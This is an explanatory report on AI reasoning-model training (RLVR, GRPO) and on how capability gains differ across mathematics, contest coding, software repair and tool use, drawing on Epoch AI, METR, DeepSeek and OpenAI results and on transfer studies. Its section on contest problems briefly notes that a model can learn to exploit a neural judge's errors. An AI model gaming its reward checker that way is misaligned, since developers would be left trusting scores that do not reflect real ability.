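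The slower trend did not last. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that the horizon without a chain of thought could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put Astra's horizon on the same tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute, based on mathematics alone. Astra's horizon is uncertain because it solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the plausible range, which runs from eight minutes to an hour, exceeds the forecast for 2028. A skill that has advanced slowly for years can evidently improve sharply with one model, which is a reason not to treat its doubling time as fixed.

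### What the acceleration in the ECI can show

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its general index, the ECI, had risen by 14 points a year since that release. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

These rates are the slopes of two straight lines, one fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the other to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later models.

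An earlier calculation, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. According to Epoch AI's summary, that calculation showed growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, starting in October 2024. The different dates make it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to reasoning models.

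Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was general, using four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted several curves to the early data for each measure and checked which best predicted later results. Progress sped up on the first three measures, where reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had.

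WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, even coding advanced at different rates depending on the setting. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

The ECI can't show whether mathematics, coding and agentic skill sped up equally. If an index were a plain average of two skills, a rise of 14 points could mean that both rose by 14, or that one rose by 28 and the other not at all. The domain versions of the ECI can also hide steadily faster growth in one domain.

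Comparing the slopes of the ECI and the separate mathematics index also doesn't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other skills. Epoch AI scaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the same values as on the ECI. Both indexes therefore rise by 20 points between those two models, regardless of how much mathematics improved relative to everything else. A change of slope within either index is still informative because it doesn't depend on the units.

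Unreleased models could change the overall trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. This is also an estimate of general progress, so it doesn't give separate rates for the three skills.

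### Work that is hard to check

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that tasks without such a check may not have improved as quickly. If so, the pace could differ most within each skill, between work that developers can score automatically and work that takes judgement.

METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models performed poorly on these tasks, but not how fast they are improving, which would require testing several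 generations of models on the same tasks. Even then, the number of useful evaluations could stay at zero for a long time while the designs gradually got better.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research work, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But four months is a short period, and the mix of work may have changed. If staff gave the agents harder jobs as the models improved, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the models' ability on a fixed set of tasks.

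## How reasoning models are trained and what that training improved first

Developers can reward a model only for successes they can recognise, and these are easiest to recognise in mathematics and contest programming. The first reasoning models improved most in those two areas. They improved less at fixing software in real repositories, and in one well-documented case a reasoning model was worse at calling tools than its predecessor.

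### From sampled answers to an updated model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training program gives the model a problem and collects several answers, which can differ because the model's output is partly random. A checker compares each answer with the known solution, or runs tests on it if it is code, and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

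*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one version of this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It judges each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A correct answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are correct. It is +2.65 if only one of the eight is correct, and +0.38 if seven are.

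When all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get all eight answers wrong about 92% of the time. With a 50% chance, the eight answers will be all correct or all wrong less than 1% of the time. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

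The size of the adjustment also has a limit. Let A be an answer's advantage, and let r be the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability before. Training tries to maximise the group's average value of

min(r × A, clip(r) × A) − β × D.

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. If ε is 0.2, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain in that step. This stops a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

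The same advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces a mistake in the chain of thought if the final number is right.

DeepSeek first applied the method directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to. But its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

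DeepSeek therefore added supervised fine-tuning for R1, the version meant for users. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science and logic. DeepSeek used that model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both problems with checkable answers and general requests.

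### Why contest problems came first

To check a contest mathematics answer, a program only has to find the final number and compare it with the right one. DeepSeek had the model put that number in a box so the program could find it. The company did not use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's errors.

Contest programming takes more preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions, and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. The sites don't publish their full tests, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test cases. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. Once a problem has good tests, a computer can check any number of answers to it.

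Checking a repair in a real repository is much slower, because the computer has to set up the software and run its tests. Suppose a developer has 10,000 tasks and samples eight answers to each. On one machine, checking all 80,000 answers would take about 13 minutes at a hundredth of a second each, but about 278 days at five minutes each. The developer can spread the work over many machines, but the model can't learn from an answer until its check has finished.

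### What o1 improved

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, a model without this training, and with an early version called o1-preview:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |

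A Codeforces rating works like a chess rating. If two competitors have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should finish ahead of the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

The 865-point difference between o1 and GPT-4o means that o1 should finish ahead in about 99% of contests.

Even within science, the gains were uneven. On the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 92.8% and GPT-4o scored 59.5%. On the biology questions, o1 scored 69.2% and GPT-4o scored 61.6%. Physics questions may depend more on long calculations, and biology questions more on facts that extra reasoning can't supply.

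The announcement gives no results for software repair in repositories, but an OpenAI paper from the following February, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), does. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview. The total gain from GPT-4o to o1, about 17 points, is substantial but much smaller than the 65-point gain between those two models on AIME.

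The paper also reports results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file programming projects (unrelated to GPT-6 Astra). o1-preview's single-attempt success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and o1 added only another 3 points, reaching 63.9%. The AIME score rose by 30 points and the Codeforces rating by 415 between o1-preview and o1, so the later training helped much more with contests than with these projects.

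These results provide little evidence about agentic skill. OpenAI hadn't trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so OpenAI used a harness called Agentless for the SWE-bench tests. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of steps, such as finding the fault and writing a repair, instead of letting it decide what to do next. A model could therefore do better on SWE-bench without getting better at working independently.

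### How R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with its earlier model V3 covers more kinds of coding. The last column below gives the reduction in failures, because a ten-point gain means more when only 20 points are left to gain.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 30% |
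| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Aider polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | 7% |

R1 also had a much higher Codeforces rating, at 2029 compared with 1134. So contest mathematics and contest programming improved together, but software repair and Aider polyglot, which *DeepSeek-R1* classes as engineering, improved only slightly.

Faulty tests don't explain the small gain on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if both models failed all of those, R1 would have failed only about 17% fewer of the remaining tasks than V3.

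The report's explanation is that checking software engineering tasks takes so long that it slows reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had therefore not used large-scale reinforcement learning extensively on these tasks, and had little training data for them. For later versions, it proposed running the checks separately, so that training didn't have to wait for them, or having the model generate many solutions and fine-tuning it on the good ones.

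According to the report, R1 "fall[s] short of DeepSeek-V3" in function calling, multi-turn tasks, complex role-playing and output in JSON, a structured data format. In function calling, the model names a tool and supplies its inputs in a form that the harness can read. A model that gets this wrong can fail an agentic task even when it has worked out what to do.

The report gives no scores for function calling, so the size of the decline is unknown. One possible cause is that almost all of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples consisted of one request and one reply. The report says this may limit R1 in longer conversations, and tool use has the same back-and-forth structure.

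R1 is therefore much better than V3 at reasoning and contest code, a little better at software repair and apparently worse at function calling, a basic part of agentic work. Epoch AI's single index, the ECI, gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1 139.7, which shows the general improvement but not the weakness in function calling.

The comparison is uncontrolled because R1 differs from V3 in its supervised fine-tuning as well as its reinforcement learning. V3 had also received some reasoning training indirectly, by learning from an earlier version of R1 built on an older model, so the table may understate what such training can do. The controlled experiments in the next section test whether training on mathematics alone improves coding or tool use.

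DeepSeek also fine-tuned much smaller models on R1's solutions and other examples, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at contest mathematics but was much worse than both at coding. It scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude. On LiveCodeBench it scored 16.9%, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o and 38.9% for Claude. The imbalance probably came partly from the model DeepSeek started with, which was already specialised in mathematics.

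### General training compared with hand-built coding strategies

The R1 results might suggest that each skill needs methods of its own. OpenAI's work on programming contests gives some evidence against this. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and combined it with a selection strategy designed by people. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked in several steps:

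- For each part of a problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs.
- It also wrote code to generate 256 test inputs.
- The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all those inputs.
- It ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the public tests among other things, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

The strategy made a large difference. The system scored 213 points out of 600 at the IOI, while 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem would have averaged 156. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows what each addition contributed to the Codeforces rating:

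| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection strategy | 2214 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 |

o3 had received much more reinforcement learning than o1 but didn't use the hand-built strategy for coding. It outscored the full o1-ioi system by 510 points, enough to finish ahead of it in about 95% of contests. On the IOI problems, a later version of o3 scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi reached that level only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

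o3 also sometimes checked its work in a way that resembled part of the hand-built strategy. It would write a slow but simple solution to a problem, run it on small inputs and compare the results with those of its faster program. The paper presents this as a strategy that emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it.

But o3's results still depended on choosing among many attempts. For the Codeforces contests, it made 1,162 attempts at each problem, and a learned scoring function helped choose which ten to submit. On one difficult problem, only six of the 1,162 attempts were correct, but the first one submitted was correct. Ten attempts chosen at random would have included a correct one only about 5% of the time. For the IOI, out of 1,024 attempts, OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most thinking. These selection methods are much simpler than the one for o1-ioi,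 but the published results don't measure what o3 would have achieved with one attempt per problem.

o3 also had more training, so the comparison shows that a developer can beat an elaborate coding strategy with more reinforcement learning, but not that general training is better than specialised training for the same amount of training. Extra training on programming did help o1, raising its rating by 134 points even without a selection strategy.

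On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. The paper takes this and the earlier gains as evidence that better reasoning carries over from contests to practical software engineering. That may be right, but the paper doesn't break down o3's training by type of problem, so some of the gain could have come from training on software repair or more practice with code tools.

### Strong software repair without long reasoning

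Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the version Anthropic released in October 2024, shows that a model could be good at software repair without this kind of reasoning. These are the results in *DeepSeek-R1*, with o1 in its December 2024 version:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1 | 79.2% | 2061 | 48.9% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 1820 | 41.6% |
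| V3 | 39.2% | 1134 | 42.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 717 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 759 | 38.8% |

Claude had the lowest rating in contest programming and the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. Its lead over R1 and o1 on that benchmark is too small to mean much, but it solved only about a fifth as many AIME math problems as they did. By contrast, o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did far better than V3 in math and programming contests but no better at software repair.

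Across these six models, the rank correlation is 0.89 between AIME and Codeforces, 0.37 between AIME and SWE-bench Verified, and only 0.03 between the two coding tests. Six models are too few for precise estimates, and removing Claude would raise the last figure considerably. Still, the results show that the word "coding" can mislead when it covers both short contest problems and repairs to large programs.

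DeepSeek used Agentless for its SWE-bench tests, so Claude's score on them is better evidence of coding skill than of agentic skill. The evidence for agentic skill is that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored high on "Claudiness", which depends mostly on agentic tests.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is another strong model released without long reasoning. Epoch AI gives the July 2025 version an ECI of 140.6, slightly above R1's 139.7. A version called Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November and scored 146.1. The July score shows that long reasoning was not the only way to reach R1's overall level, though K2 came out six months after R1 and benefited from other advances. The ECI is also a general index that doesn't measure agentic coding separately.

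### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the value of reasoning training in terms of computing power. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the amount of computing power a developer would have needed in pretraining to get the same score without reasoning training, divided by the amount the developer actually used.

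Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute across a family of models. It used the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, then divided this by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

Suppose GPT-4o scores 50% on a test and the curve predicts 73% for a model with ten times the compute. If a reasoning model based on GPT-4o scores 73%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. On a test with a flatter curve, the same improvement in score might take a hundred times the compute, so it would count as a gain of 100.

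Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It also estimated gains on MATH and a mock version of AIME, and for several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to the extra thinking. Because the two effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times each. The split is approximate because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Extended thinking increased its output by another 10 to 20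 times. The developer saves on pretraining, but the longer answers cost more each time the model runs.

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, and that o3 was based on GPT-4o, although it may have been based on GPT-4.1. The models may have seen some of the test questions in training. Epoch AI thinks the estimate could be too low because it leaves out other improvements in training methods.

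The tenfold gain comes from three tests of reasoning in mathematics or science, and gains varied even among these tests. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI didn't estimate the gain for software repair or tool use, so the tenfold figure can't be used to compare reasoning, coding and agentic skills.

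Epoch AI also compared ordinary scores across a wider range of benchmarks. Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on most of them, usually by more than five points, but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth. The tests with little or no gain included GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, and a test of creative writing. Epoch AI suggests that mathematics improved more because its answers are easier to check and because developers have worked harder on it. The difference in effort seems necessary to explain the GeoBench result, because a program can check a photograph's coordinates about as easily as the answer to a contest problem.

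This sample of benchmarks probably has the same bias as METR's comparison of domains, because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. The high share of benchmarks that improved may therefore overstate how widely reasoning training helps in ordinary work.

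## Whether training on one kind of reasoning task improves others

DeepSeek's R1 became much better at mathematics and programming contests together, but DeepSeek had trained it on both. Several research groups have trained open models on mathematics alone and then tested them on code. Mathematics training usually helped with at least some coding tests, but how much scores changed, and sometimes whether they rose or fell, depended on the training method, the test and the model.

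### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. One copy learned by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct final answers. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions to the same problems by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One imitated solutions with a long chain of thought, and the other imitated solutions without one. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer.

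| Test | Base | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

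RL on mathematics problems raised the model's LiveCodeBench score by 11 points, even though it had not practised programming. Training it to imitate long solutions to the same problems improved its mathematics almost as much as RL did, but lowered its programming score by 8 points.

The team also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models and found the same pattern, with gains carrying over to other areas more consistently in RL models than in SFT models. They measured this with a "transferability index", which divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead, so the raw scores are a better guide. For example, the RL copy gets 80, while the copy that imitated short solutions gets 742 even though its programming got worse. The second copy's ACPBench score rose more than sixfold, which dominates its average gain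 outside mathematics, and its small gain in mathematics makes the ratio larger still.

Huan and colleagues suggest that RL does less damage because it changes the model less. They compared each trained copy's next-token probabilities with the base model's and found much smaller differences after RL than after SFT. On mathematics problems, the words that RL affected most were connectives such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words irrelevant to the task. This makes sense because RL reinforces answers that the model wrote itself, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's writing.

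### Mathematics, code and knowledge

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 existing RL-trained models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the areas each model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, with eight of the 18 models getting worse even in the areas they were trained on and six improving outside them.

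The team then ran a controlled experiment on the smallest of the models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It trained three copies with RL, each on 40,000 problems of one kind: mathematics, coding, or knowledge questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics also improved coding. Training on coding had a weaker and less consistent effect on mathematics. Both kinds of training lowered scores on knowledge tests in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Oddly, training on knowledge questions improved mathematics but lowered scores on the knowledge tests, perhaps because those tests have little in common with one another.

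The paper's main conclusion is that gains from RL don't reliably carry over to new areas. That is a fair summary for someone who wants a model to answer legal questions, but it understates the link between mathematics and code. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, even though it improved at coding. The "elsewhere" average includes both coding and knowledge tests and gives every question equal weight, so the tests with the most questions affect it most. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a small Llama model from Meta, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant.

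The starting model may also have made transfer harder to detect. It had been trained on R1's solutions, so before the experiment began it may already have learned the habits that help with both mathematics and code.

### Easy and hard tasks

A model can improve at easy coding problems without improving much at hard ones. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each copy was trained on 3,000 problems from one of six areas. The areas were mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means working out what a program would do without running it.

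Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose even when the training problems came from another area, while scores on logic, simulation and table questions improved mainly when the model was trained on that type of question. Within coding, training on other areas clearly raised scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which require short and fairly simple programs, but helped much less on LiveCodeBench.

The researchers attribute this to pretraining data that contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice brings out what the model already knows about them. They didn't test this by changing the pretraining data, and other differences between the areas could produce the same pattern.

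They did test the effect of difficulty. One copy of the 7-billion-weight model trained on a full range of mathematics problems and another on a selection of mainly harder ones. These are their best scores in the first 200 training steps:

| Test | Full range | Mainly harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (a selection from MATH) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 82.3 | 73.1 |
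| LiveCodeBench | 11.1 | 10.7 |

Training on the harder problems was better for mathematics but worse for simple programming. The copy's accuracy on HumanEval collapsed after about 100 steps. A developer who chose training problems only by their effect on AIME could therefore weaken the model's coding without noticing.

Another copy, trained on all six areas together, did about as well in each area as the copy trained only on that area, and sometimes better. For each area, it was trained on the same 3,000 problems as the specialised copy, plus 15,000 from the other five, so the extra problems at least did no obvious harm.

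### One set of mathematics problems, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used RL to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' work. They also trained a copy of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems.

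| Test | Qwen base | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
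| ToolUse (writing a tool call) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After the same mathematics training, Qwen got better at CodeContests, science and planning, and Gemma got worse at all three. Qwen lost 8 points on ToolUse, while Gemma gained 9. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though on two of those eight, one model's score changed by less than a point.

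This is a strong reason not to generalise from one model, but the two models were not quite comparable. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics itself, so it had less improvement to transfer.

Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to present its answers properly. Huan and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen model at 10.7 on ACPBench, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3. A gap that large must come mostly from how each team ran the test, perhaps because one team had trouble extracting the model's answers. The 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues reported therefore probably doesn't come entirely from better planning.

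Losses can have equally mundane causes. In one ToolUse question, the model had to request five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen model wrote a single correct call. After mathematics training, it wrote the same call but then added a request for the tool's output and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. The model still chose the right tool but no longer stopped after calling it. In a real harness, which returns the result as soon as the model makes a call, the mistake might not have mattered.

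Adding the coding problems raised Qwen's CodeContests score by nearly 7 points compared with training on mathematics alone. LiveCodeBench rose by only 1.4 points, and ToolUse and IFEval fell further. Surprisingly, AIME 2024 rose by another 13 points, although code took up about a tenth of the training problems and the number of steps was the same. This looks like transfer from code to mathematics, but each mixture was used in only one training run, and two runs on identical data could differ.

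Cheng, Huang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with SFT, using 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. SFT made Qwen far better at mathematics than RL did, with a score of 63.0 on AIME 2024. The earlier study's finding that RL is slightly better for mathematics therefore depends on the amount of RL and how it is done. SFT again did as much damage outside mathematics. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score fell to 18.8 and its ToolUse score to 4.1, while Gemma got worse on all 14 non-mathematics tests.

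Both SFT models scored exactly zero on HaluEval, where the answer is "Yes" or "No". Guessing would have scored much higher, so both models must have failed to answer in the required form. ToolUse cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and models that had learned to write very long solutions may have run out of space. SFT made these models less useful on such tests, but the scores don't show that it erased what they knew.

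### How training could help one task and ruin another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism for these mixed results. In their account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes some strategies more common and others rarer, and this change carries over to new tasks that the model represents similarly to the training problems. Performance on a new task then improves or worsens depending on whether the favoured strategies work on it.

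In the simplest version, the model carries out any suitable strategy perfectly, and training continues until only the most favoured strategies survive. Let S be the strategies that survive and M the strategies that solve a new task. If P₀ is the model's probability of choosing a strategy before training, its chance of success afterwards is

P₀(strategies in both S and M) / P₀(strategies in S).

The survivors share out the probability of the strategies that disappeared, and their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

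Suppose a model chooses search (trying out possibilities) with probability 0.5, algebra with 0.3 and simulation with 0.2. If mathematics training keeps only search and algebra, which had a combined probability of 0.8, search rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and algebra to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

| Strategies that solve the new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 50% | 62.5% |
| Algebra only | 30% | 37.5% |
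| Simulation only | 20% | 0% |
| Search or simulation | 70% | 62.5% |

The model has learned nothing new, but it improves on two of these tasks and fails completely on another. It also gets worse at the last task, even though one of the remaining strategies still works there.

The same training problems could help one model and harm another, depending on each model's starting probabilities. A second model might begin with 0.2 for search, 0.2 for algebra and 0.6 for simulation. The same training would raise its success on algebra-only tasks from 20% to 50%, but lower its success on simulation-only tasks by 60 percentage points instead of 20.

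Which strategies survive depends on their support. For each strategy, the theory adds up the training problems it solves, giving more weight to those that resemble the new task. Only the strategies with the highest total remain. This is an extreme case, and real training stops earlier. For a single training problem, the formula before that point is

new probability ∝ old probability × (change on the training problem)^c,

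where c measures how similar the new task is to the training problem. If training cuts simulation from 20% to 5% on that problem, then on a new task with the same starting probabilities and a similarity of 0.5, simulation falls only to about 10%. With a similarity of zero, nothing changes.

The same account explains why SFT tends to do more damage. RL rewards any strategy that leads to the right answer, while SFT reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions. If all the examples used algebra, tasks that need search would suffer too. The actual examples came from a Qwen model, whose habits are probably closer to the Qwen student's than to Gemma's. That would explain why Gemma lost more.

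There is some direct evidence that RL narrows the choice of strategies. The researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before mathematics training, and 16 more after it. They used a language model to identify the strategy in each answer, and did not tell it which model had written each answer when it grouped them. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model originally used binary search (repeatedly halving a sorted list) in eight answers, compared pairs one by one in six and used a third method in two. After training, it used binary search in all 16.

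But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may have been rare in the untrained model rather than new, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The theory's weakness is that it explains the results after the fact. The researchers didn't work out in advance which strategies each test requires, so they couldn't predict that Gemma would lose points on planning or gain them on ToolUse. The theory also assumes that training leaves the model's internal representation of each problem unchanged, which is a considerable simplification.

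### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, the untrained model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. The usual test is pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem with a success rate of p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the earlier example, training can raise the model's score with one attempt per task but lower it with 64. Suppose nine-tenths of the tasks need search and one-tenth need simulation. With one attempt per task, the model solves 47% before training and 56% after. With 64 attempts, it solves almost all the tasks before training but only 90% after, because it no longer uses simulation.

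*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. Its success rate in one attempt at those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On AIME 2024, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once after RL, but before RL it had solved those 19 and four more.

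Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that current RL makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. But a Qwen model distilled from R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, presumably because R1 used approaches that the smaller model lacked.

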